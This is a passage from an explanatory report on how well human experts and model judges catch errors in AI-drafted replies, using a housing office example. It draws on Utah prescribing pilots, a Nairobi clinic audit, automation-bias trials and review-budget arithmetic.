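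Chen and colleagues also describe a version that gives a less informative judge less weight, which protects against the bad case. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.7, and the margin falls only slightly, to 2.7 points. An older method, common in disease screening, estimates how often the judge passes good outputs and fails bad ones, then uses those rates to correct the judge's overall pass rate. With the same numbers, its margin would be about five points.

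The experts have to grade a random sample of replies, which *Metric Match* (2026) describes as the usual practice. If the lawyers graded only replies that the judge had flagged, they would never see the failures it had missed. Each language also needs its own correction, since a judge may be strict in one and lenient in another. Dividing the 400 expert grades among ten languages leaves 40 for each, with a margin of error of almost nine points.

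A corrected score describes the whole set and can't show which outputs are bad. In the example, the experts failed 48 of the 400 outputs. The judge passed 28 of those 48 and failed four that the experts passed, so it missed more than half of the failures even though its disagreement rate was only 8%.

### What the judge may score alone

The housing office can use these checks to decide how to score each part of a reply.

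| What needs scoring | Who scores it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct hearing date | Judge alone, in each language where it has passed the check | The rubric contains the answer |
| Invented rules or other unexpected errors | Judge flags, lawyer decides | Criteria can't list every error, and checks of each claim flag many other statements |
| Clear and considerate tone | Judge, with the average corrected from expert grades | Errors on single replies matter less here |
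| Demographic bias | Lawyers and people from the affected groups | All five judges in the Rwandan study missed it |
| Advice on which lawyers differ | Several lawyers | Judges tend to side with the majority |
| Replies about urgent evictions | Lawyer reads every one, judge gives a second check | One missed failure could cost a tenant her home |

The row on disputed advice is based partly on a Thai bar exam study that Nagl reviews. Three human examiners disagreed on how to mark an answer where the official grading rules gave no guidance. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the defensible minority view. An office that used a model judge to settle such disputes would probably never learn that they existed.

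Even when the model judge scores replies alone, a lawyer should regularly read a random sample of the replies it passed, ideally about 300, to look for errors it missed. Reading the replies it failed shows only how many it failed wrongly.

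## Placing human review in the live process

A test score summarizes thousands of replies, so it can't show whether the one a tenant receives is correct. A reviewer can prevent a bad reply from doing harm only by seeing it in time. The housing office has four options: a lawyer can read every draft before it goes out, read only the drafts that a rule or a program flags, read a sample of replies afterwards, or read a reply once somebody complains.

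### What each arrangement can still prevent

The table estimates lawyers' time for an office that sends 50,000 replies a year. It allows five minutes for each reply and 30 for each complaint, because a lawyer handling a complaint also has to put things right.

| Arrangement | Harm it can still prevent | Added delay | Lawyers' time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft before release | Any error the lawyer notices | Minutes to days, for every tenant | About 4,200 hours |
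| Flagged drafts before release (10% of the total) | Errors the lawyer notices in flagged drafts | The same, but only for flagged drafts | About 420 hours |
| Sampled audit afterwards (5%) | Repeats of the error, and sometimes harm that builds slowly | None | About 210 hours |
| Complaints (0.5%) | Repeats of the error, and harm the office can undo | None | About 125 hours |

Full review would take two or three lawyers who did nothing else. The delay depends on how busy they are. If drafts arrive at random and reading times vary a lot, the average time from a draft's arrival to its approval is roughly 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number of drafts a lawyer can read in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. If a lawyer can read 12 drafts an hour, the average time to approval is 20 minutes when nine arrive each hour, but an hour when 11 arrive. She will also be tempted to skim as the queue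 grows, so if an office staffs for its average workload, its reviews will be least careful when it is busiest.

The review process needs a separate plan for nights and weekends. A tenant who writes on Friday evening about a hearing on Monday can't wait for the office to open. The system could immediately send her a fixed message that a lawyer has approved in advance, with the phone number of an emergency adviser.

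Reviewing only flagged drafts costs much less, but it works only if the flags catch the bad drafts. A program that judges a draft's quality will miss many omissions, as Fox and colleagues found with medical notes. Flagging based on the tenant's situation is safer, because a draft that leaves out the hearing date may look fine even when the tenant's message mentions a court. A Utah pilot that uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions takes this approach. It sends a request straight to a clinician if there are signs of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy, and patients can ask for human review at any time.

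Complaints come only from people who realise that something went wrong. A tenant who never learned that she could contest her eviction won't complain about the reply that failed to mention it.

The office can combine several arrangements. If evictions make up 3% of its messages, a lawyer can read all 1,500 of those drafts in about 125 hours a year. The office can also flag risky messages about arrears and benefits, and audit a sample of the rest.

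### Utah's acne prescriptions

An organisation can also start with full review and relax it as evidence accumulates. Bruce (October 2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. The AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, "hard stops" block or escalate certain cases, including patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

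ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of the stages.

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
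| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | None stated |

The state's description matches this one, but some press accounts differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), for example, describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third.

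To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state of Utah. The state also requires that the system miss no hard stops "across hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of only 100 patients. The pilot lasts 12 months. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm and from implying that the state endorses its product.

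### What 100 clean cases can rule out

Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. By the 3/n rule, the true error rate is probably below 3%. That still allows up to 15 faulty prescriptions for every 500 later patients, and from the second stage on, patients receive their prescriptions before a physician sees them. The 3% limit also covers only errors that physicians notice. If they miss half, the limit doubles to about 6%.

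Nolla can advance on weaker evidence than 100 cases without a physician objection. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the Wilson interval for the true agreement rate runs from 89% to 98%, so they might object to as many as one prescription in nine. The psychiatric pilot has a stricter rule, requiring more than 98% agreement on its first 250 renewals, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Agreement of exactly 98%, just short of that threshold, would put the true rate between about 95% and 99%.

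The requirement to miss no hard stops may be the least informative, because few early patients will have a condition that should block them. If five did and the system stopped all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. Nolla could get much better evidence before launch by testing the system on a few hundred invented patients it should turn away, including some who mention the reason only in passing.

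Utah's first AI prescribing pilot had a similar weakness. The company Doctronic runs the system, which renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The system could originally leave the full-review stage after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one per drug. The Utah Office of AI Policy now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group advances. The state also removed two drugs from the list. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that several were removed because of safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats.

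In the Doctronic pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because nobody reviewed a renewal again once the first physician had approved it.

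The reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own, although the state has begun an independent review. This creates an awkward incentive, because a company's system can leave full review sooner if the company's physicians read less carefully. Someone with no stake in the system's progress should recheck a random sample of the approvals.

Cautious systems create the opposite pressure, to escalate fewer cases. Doctronic's physicians considered 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. Utah says it wants companies to gain nothing by escalating less, but fewer escalations presumably mean lower physician costs. A change that reduces needless escalations may also let through cases that a physician should see, so the company should test the change on both kinds of cases.

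The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected to the refill pilot, arguing that each refill needs a clinical reassessment to adjust doses and check for side effects or new drug interactions. If the board is right, a high agreement rate doesn't justify reviewing only a sample of refills, because the reassessment is part of the patient's care as well as a check on the AI.

### When to go back a stage

In Utah, a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach stops the AI from prescribing on its own and returns it to full physician review. The company must also tell the state within 24 hours. The rule is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing the event.

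The monthly sample is a weak backup. If the acne system writes one harmful prescription a month, a 10% sample has only a 61% chance of including at least one of them during the third stage, which can last about nine months at most.

A sample is better at detecting a general decline, if the trigger allows for chance. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. If the true rate is 96% and physicians review 100 prescriptions a month, agreement will fall below 95% by chance about one month in five. A trigger of nine or more disagreements would give a false alarm about one month in 50, and it would catch a drop to 90% agreement about two months in three.

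A count of disagreements doesn't show how serious each one is, so reviewers should also grade their severity. Doctronic does this, and the cases it had reported by early 2026 ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. For the housing office, one missing hearing date should be enough to return all eviction replies to full review, while replies about repairs can stay at their current level of review.

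### An audit in Nairobi

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of AI advice at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who aren't physicians but can diagnose and prescribe. Staff could press a button to send a patient's de-identified notes to GPT-4o for suggestions. The team randomly sampled consultations from July to September 2024, keeping patient age groups in proportion. The planned 1,500 records were enough to estimate a 2% error rate to within one percentage point, even with a design effect of 2.

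The clinic network advertised for physicians to review the records, and 162 people applied. It hired 30 and trained them for half a day. They then scored 30 practice records, and the team compared their scores with answers that four other physicians had agreed on.

The reviewers found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 of the 1,469 responses they formally evaluated (3.4%). In one, the model expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". In others, it flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. The reviewers also found potentially harmful advice, most often about medication, in 115 responses (7.8%). An audit that looked only for fabricated or inaccurate content would have missed many of these.

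The clinical officers were already reviewing the AI's advice, since they decided whether to use it, yet 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) appeared at least partly in their final notes. They accepted help less readily, as only 118 of the 547 records whose original notes raised a safety concern showed a reduced risk after the officer consulted the AI.

The 58% may overstate the AI's influence. A later check of the most serious cases found that many were judgement calls, and in most of them the model had left something out, for example by endorsing a mistake already in the officer's notes. Some officers may therefore have kept to their own plans. One reviewer accounted for ten of the 37 major concerns, so some of the total may reflect that person's strictness.

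Follow-up found that none of the patients had come to harm, so a system based on complaints would probably have missed all 115 cases. The audit came too late to protect those patients, because the network began recruiting reviewers four months after the last consultation. An office that wants to correct advice while it still matters should audit its replies within days.

### What makes a review real

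The reviewer has to be qualified in the subject of the reply and up to date. The Nairobi panel required a current medical licence and active practice, and 116 of the 162 applicants didn't meet the minimum requirements.

The reviewer also needs the source material. A housing lawyer needs the tenant's original message, the case file and the relevant rule as well as the draft. Doctronic's physicians judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so they may not have known about a new illness or medicine the AI had failed to ask about. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing health record.

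The office should limit how many drafts a lawyer reviews in an hour and leave spare capacity for difficult ones. She must be able to reject a draft without a manager's permission and without hurting her performance figures. A draft should stay unsent until she approves it, because a system that releases drafts automatically after an hour provides no real review during busy periods.

For each draft, the office should record the original text, the final text, the reviewer, the time spent, the reasons for any change and the model version. Without the original text, nobody can later tell what the reviewer corrected.

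Finally, the reviewer needs someone to ask when she isn't sure. Utah requires companies in its prescribing pilots to give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional. The housing office could name a senior lawyer for each day, with a deputy for evenings.

A signature is a poor substitute for these conditions. Every prescription in Utah's pilots is issued under a physician's licence, even in the third stage of the acne pilot, when physicians might never read nine out of ten prescriptions. Patients can learn from the licence who is responsible for their prescription, but not whether anyone checked it.

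### Signs of rubber-stamping

A reviewer who approves 400 drafts in an hour spends nine seconds on each. Most people need more than a minute just to read a 300-word reply, without opening the tenant's file. If reviewers approve nearly every draft within a few seconds, that is therefore strong evidence that they aren't reading them. Other warning signs are bursts of approvals at the end of the day, edits that only change greetings, case files that reviewers never open, and reviews that take as long for repairs as for evictions.

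A high approval rate can also mean that the drafts are good, so the office should have another lawyer audit some of the approved ones. If the first reviewer correctly rejects 1% of all drafts, and the audit finds serious faults in 4% of those she approved, she is catching only about one faulty draft in five. The office can measure how many faults she catches more directly by planting known faults among the drafts.

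The office should look at the reviewer's workload before blaming her. If she has to clear 400 drafts every day, her replacement will probably skim them too.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (INNOQ's *Article 14* reproduces the wording). These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or stop it, and to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny (activeMind.legal). Under Article 26(2), organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, and reviewers who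 know about automation bias can still be prone to it.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Under the original Act, that date applied to systems already on the market. A European housing office would probably fall under the high-risk rules if it used AI to decide who qualifies for a benefit, but probably not if it used AI only to draft replies about repairs.

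Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own requirements for a pilot but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to include a disclaimer in AI-generated clinical messages, with instructions for reaching a person. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are those that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

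AB 3030 doesn't define how thorough that review has to be. If a doctor clicks "approve" after three seconds and the clinic drops the notice, the patient gets a barely checked message with no warning that AI drafted it. Without a record of review times, it would be hard to show that the doctor hadn't read the message. A clinic can reduce this risk by keeping the notice on every AI-drafted message, even after a doctor approves it.

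## How many errors expert reviewers catch

A housing lawyer who opens the tenant's file and reads the whole draft will still miss some errors. Her *detection rate* is the share of errors she notices. Researchers have estimated this rate for clinicians, mostly by planting errors in AI-written medical text and counting how many the clinicians correct. The rates are so low that no office should assume its reviewers catch most errors.

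### Errors in drafted replies

According to PcMED Project, the 20 physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues failed to fix two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four.

Many of the physicians who missed an error had still edited the draft. The medical reference service epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. If that range applies to each of the four drafts, seven to nine physicians sent each one unchanged. Since 13 to 15 left each error in place, at least four of them must have edited the draft. An office that treats edits as proof of careful reading would have accepted these reviews.

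The physicians' impressions of the drafts were no more reliable. In a survey, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

These figures are rough because they come from 20 people and four errors. Five physicians caught the missing advice about the child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a rate with a 95% interval of 11% to 47%. The simulation may also exaggerate how often faulty drafts reach patients, because clinicians often don't use the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies of drafted replies, including three live trials in which clinicians at first used only 12% to 20% of the drafts. In one of those trials, 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. But clinicians will presumably use more drafts as the models improve, and in that same trial the share of drafts used had risen to 36% by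 the follow-up, when nurses had joined.

Junior clinicians did worse on a different task. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which these clinicians looked for fabrications in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of the fabrications, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They were no better at spotting fabrications when the clinical stakes were higher, so offices may not be able to count on reviewers to catch more errors in high-stakes cases. More experienced clinicians might do better.

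If 500 of the 50,000 replies the housing office drafts each year are dangerous, and its lawyers read every draft but catch only a third of the dangerous ones, about 333 dangerous replies still go out. If the lawyers catch 15.8%, about 421 go out.

### Wrong advice and worse decisions

The AI's output can also make reviewers less accurate. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, describes a trial in Pakistan. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. One group received recommendations without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of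 the six patients. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in then graded the participants' reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

The group with sound advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%; after statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Half of the second group's cases contained an error, so if those cases account for the whole gap, the unadjusted loss on each was about 23 points. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

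The trial had no untrained group, so it can't support Ashoo's conclusion that training in AI made no difference. It does show that 20 hours of training are not enough to protect physicians from bad advice. The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from physicians losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) measured how well clinicians made decisions alone and with AI. They gave 259 American clinicians real cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them whether to give each of three treatments. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause this breathing emergency, alone or together. The AI produced a score for each disease instead of text. On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right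 decision 62% of the time without it and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong prediction. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain a little of the drop, but the survey took only about 20 minutes.

### Invented cases in court filings

In law, the evidence comes from errors that an opponent or a judge noticed, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from it. It does show that a lawyer's signature doesn't guarantee the lawyer checked the filing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, one lawyer used ChatGPT for his research and a colleague signed the filing without reading the cases it cited, several of which ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find those cases, and in 2023 a federal judge in New York fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

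The colleague who signed had the qualifications of an expert reviewer but skipped an easy check. Ashoo divides the checking of an AI answer into three steps: whether the sources exist and contain what the answer claims, whether the answer interprets them correctly, and whether its conclusion follows and suits the particular patient. An invented case fails the first step. A real case that is misinterpreted in the draft is much harder to notice, so the filings that have embarrassed lawyers probably show only the more obvious errors.

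Software can look up every case, statute and regulation in a draft before a lawyer sees it. The housing office should use it for that, so the lawyer can spend their time on the interpretation and the conclusion.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias explains much of this. After seeing wrong predictions, the clinicians whom Jabbour and colleagues tested gave 55% of the treatments that patients didn't need, up from 40%, and missed 41% of the treatments that patients did need, up from 31%. These errors followed the AI's predictions in both directions, which suggests that the clinicians weren't merely distracted. Accuracy fell by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training, and by 10 points among physicians, although the study was too small to compare the two groups formally.

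Fluent writing makes the bias worse. When a junior colleague doesn't understand a case, their note often has vague wording or missing reasoning. A language model's false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones, so a reviewer loses the warning signs she relies on when checking people's work.

Time pressure probably matters in a busy clinic, but it can't be the whole explanation. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each patient, which is longer than most reviewers of drafted messages will have, and they could use conventional diagnostic resources.

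Serious errors are also much rarer in a live service than in these experiments. Four of Biro's 18 drafts were faulty, as were half of the flawed group's recommendations in Pakistan. If 1% of drafts contain a dangerous error, a lawyer who reads 20 drafts a day sees about one dangerous error a week. Reviewers find it hard to stay alert for such rare errors, so they may well catch a smaller share in live use than in the experiments. However, the participants knew that no real patient would suffer, and some may have tried less hard than they would at work.

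Minor errors can be common even when serious ones are rare. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) reports that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained fabrications and 47% left out relevant facts. But the errors averaged 0.57 on a harm scale that runs to 7, and only three scored 4 or more. GPT-4 is an old model, but this pattern is familiar. Reviewers who spend their attention on harmless errors have less left for dangerous ones. Preum, a researcher quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), warns of doctors "playing AI janitor".

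Omissions are especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to remember or reread the source and notice that something from it is missing. Model judges also have trouble catching omissions, so an automated check won't necessarily find the ones a reviewer misses. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites four audits of AI-written medical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors.

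Fox and colleagues' own audit put omissions at only 23.1%, and it shows how much such figures depend on how an error is defined. They collected 565 notes that three commercial products had written from 142 consultations, and had AI models search the notes for possible errors and then try to refute each one. In a sample of 1,295 possible errors, the reviewing model confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. A vendor that says its reviewers "catch 90% of errors" may therefore just be defining errors narrowly. Experiments with planted errors largely avoid this problem because the researchers know exactly what they planted, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes by itself.

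### Showing reviewers how far to trust an answer

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings help. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six patients and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. The design partly resembled that of the earlier trial in Pakistan, but all the physicians faced the same errors and only one group received help. That group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

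The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the real gain could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show whether the benchmark figure helped. The lights seem more likely to have helped, because a physician who knows that a model is right 90% of the time still doesn't know which answers are wrong.

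A housing office could put a similar light beside each draft, but a bad draft might get a green light. Language models often agree with one another when they are wrong, and three of them may all overlook a missing hearing date. The office should therefore measure how often its lawyers catch planted errors, both in drafts marked green and in the rest. If that rate falls once the lights are in place, the lights are changing where errors get through instead of reducing them.

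### Withholding doubtful answers

A system can also hide its output when it is likely to be wrong and leave the decision to the clinician. Jabbour and colleagues showed some participants the message "the model defers to you" instead of the AI's prediction when that prediction was wrong. Each participant had to confirm beforehand that the message expressed no opinion about the patient.

| Decisions where the AI tended to be wrong | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
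|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its normal level but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians apparently took a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had just confirmed that it didn't mean that. They may also have paid more attention to the diseases for which the AI showed a score. In respiratory failure, missing a treatment may be more harmful than giving an unnecessary one, so the version with better overall accuracy isn't clearly safer.

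Missed treatment rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people. The researchers treated this comparison as exploratory.

A real system would do worse than this because it cannot identify which of its predictions are wrong. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to make the test more realistic.

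If the housing office's system can't tell whether a tenant has a court hearing, it should print a question in the draft, such as "Is there a hearing date? Check the court letter." If it leaves out the paragraph about the hearing instead, the lawyer may assume there isn't one. The draft should not be sent until the lawyer has answered the question.

### Pointing to what may be missing

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a tool that highlights possible omissions from medical summaries. A language model rates each sentence of the source record five times on whether it is important and whether the summary covers it. The tool averages the ratings and highlights sentences that look both important and missing.

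The developers set the two cutoffs using documents whose omissions were already labelled. They chose cutoffs that made them 95% confident the tool would leave no more than 15% of omissions unhighlighted on average. This requires at least 19 labelled documents, because with fewer, even perfect results would not justify 95% confidence. The guarantee holds only on average, and only for documents like the labelled ones. A tool that meets its target overall could still miss most omissions in Somali, so the housing office would need labelled cases in each language.

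In a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews, the share of omissions covered rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with no increase in review time. This is the most encouraging result among the remedies, but the share that clinicians detected themselves rose only to 60.3%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from omissions that the tool highlighted and clinicians had not found on their own, which helps patients only if someone acts on the highlights.

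The tool also works much better on short sources. It highlighted 29% of the sentences in conversations between doctors and patients, but 66% in long hospital records, or about 236 sentences per patient. A clinician with that much to check might as well read the whole record. A tenant's message and a two-page court letter are closer in length to the conversations, so this approach looks promising for the housing office.

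A cheaper version needs no software. Before opening the draft, the lawyer reads the tenant's message and lists the few things the reply must contain, then checks the draft for each one. None of these experiments tested this method, but it directly addresses the reason omissions are hard to see, and the lawyer forms her own view of the case before the draft can influence her.

### Second readers and better drafts

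Two reviewers who each catch a third of the errors would together catch 56% if they worked independently. Real reviewers will catch fewer, because a lawyer is more likely to miss an error that another lawyer has missed. They also have to read the draft separately. The lawyer who signed the *Mata* filing was in effect a second reader, but he relied on the first reader's work.

Better drafts contain fewer errors for reviewers to miss. According to Dartmouth, adapting the AI to the way an individual physician communicates improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%. This probably helps more than most on-screen warnings. But reviewers may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, because those errors are rarer and a physician may be least inclined to question a draft in her own style. An office that improves its drafts should therefore measure its reviewers' detection rate again.

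### When the model is better than the reviewer

All of this assumes that a reviewer's changes are improvements. Arora and colleagues tested that assumption for HealthBench by asking physicians to improve on model answers. Physicians improved on answers from OpenAI's autumn 2024 models but not on those from its April 2025 models. Physicians who wrote without a model answer scored much lower than those who had either set of answers. HealthBench's criteria reward completeness, which favours long answers, and an unchanged average can hide dangerous replies that physicians fixed and good ones that they made worse. Even so, models have improved a great deal since April 2025, and there is little reason to think that physicians' editing has kept up.

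A Korean study found something similar in emergency discharge notes. Six physicians wrote 300 notes without AI and 300 with the help of AI drafts, and both sets were compared with the 300 unedited drafts. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reported that the notes written with AI help were better than those written without it on every measure. But they scored slightly lower on completeness than the unedited drafts, at 4.23 against 4.34 out of 5. Physicians may have been right to cut some of the details.

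Whether review helps on balance depends on three rates. Let e be the share of drafts with a serious error, d the reviewer's detection rate, and s the share of good drafts into which she introduces a serious error. If she properly fixes every error that she detects, the error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)s

and review lowers it only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × s. In an oncology simulation that Hu and colleagues include, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. A reviewer who catches a third of such errors still does more good than harm as long as she spoils fewer than one good draft in 40. If the model improves until only 1% of its drafts are dangerous, she has to spoil fewer than one in 300. The same lawyer, working exactly as carefully as before, can go from being a safeguard to being a source of errors because the model got better.

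Hardly anyone measures s, which requires checking whether reviewers' changes were right. Detection studies count the errors reviewers miss, and an office's records show how many changes they make. The housing office could have a second lawyer compare 100 edited replies with their original drafts, without knowing which version came from the model.

Reviewers and answer keys can also be wrong about what counts as an error. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Several answers first counted as wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found mistakes in the human solutions. A physicist can settle such a dispute by redoing the calculation. Likewise, a lawyer who thinks a draft states the wrong deadline should check the regulation before correcting it. This matters most in the areas where she feels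 surest, because she is least likely to look those up.

### Why keep a reviewer anyway

The best argument for review is that the reviewer often knows things that the model doesn't. In HealthBench, the physicians and the model worked from the same conversation, so the test didn't measure this advantage. A housing adviser may know that the tenant can't read English well, that the court has moved its hearings to another building, or that the office promised her something on the phone last week. The reviewers in Nairobi knew that an oxygen level of 95% is normal at the city's altitude. Some of these facts can and should go into the model's prompt, but nobody can write them all down in advance.

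Models also make errors that a person would hardly ever make, and a reviewer who was at the consultation can spot some of them at once. Two of the three products that Fox and colleagues audited described physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one such consultation, the clinician said she couldn't examine the patient, but the note described an examination of the rash. Other notes gave patients invented identities or recorded a treatment that the clinician had explicitly taken back. Physicians also make many mistakes in their notes. In one vendor's comparison, which Fox and colleagues cite, raters found fabrications in 20% of physician-written notes and 31% of AI-written ones. But physicians tend to make mistakes that other physicians have learned to look for.

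Even when a model is more accurate on average than its reviewer, the reviewer can still catch some of its errors if the two fail on different cases. In a study of retina specialists' answers to patients, also in the review by Hu and colleagues, answers that experts wrote with GPT-4 were rated higher for quality than those of either the experts or the models alone. The advantage disappears if the reviewer simply follows the model, as automation bias leads reviewers to do.

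The remaining argument for human review is accountability. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American physicians, said in 2024 that a physician is "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and should answer for any harm, as Ashoo notes. A patient or tenant needs someone who can explain a decision, correct it and face consequences for it. A language model can do only part of that. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the Dartmouth study, doesn't foresee a time when the system can answer patients unless a clinician edits the reply first.

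Accountability gives a reviewing lawyer a reason to be careful, but it doesn't enable her to find the errors. If she catches a third of them and takes the blame for the rest, the arrangement protects the company that sold the system more than it protects the tenant. It is fairer to hold her responsible for a few things she can check, such as the hearing date, the facts in the file and whether the tenant can follow the advice. The organisation should be responsible for everything else, because it chose the model and decided how much time she had to read.

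## Dividing a fixed budget and deciding when to retest

An organisation that decides how much time its reviewers have also decides, roughly, how many errors they will catch:

errors caught = N × e × c × d

Here N is the number of outputs, e is the share with a serious error, c is the share of those errors that reach a reviewer, and d is the detection rate. Because the terms multiply, a low value for any one of them limits their product. If only a fifth of the errors reach a reviewer, even perfect reviewers can't catch more than a fifth of them.

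### What a review budget buys

In an invented case larger than the housing office, a national advice service sends 100,000 replies a month, of which 2%, or 2,000, are seriously wrong. Each review costs $10, for about five minutes of a lawyer's time at $120 an hour. The lawyers notice 30% of the errors in the replies they review, roughly the rate that the experiments with clinicians suggest.

| Drafts reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Monthly cost | Cost per error caught |
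|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2,000 | 600 | $1,000,000 | About $1,670 |
| A random tenth | 200 | 60 | $100,000 | About $1,670 |
| A flagged tenth that holds 60% of the errors | 1,200 | 360 | $100,000 | About $280 |

Reviewing a random sample is useful for measuring the error rate, but it catches no more errors per review than full review does. Reviewing flagged drafts catches six times as many, because 12% of them are wrong instead of 2%. Reviewing every draft instead of only the flagged tenth would catch another 240 errors for another $900,000, or $3,750 each. But with flagging alone, 1,640 bad replies go out every month.

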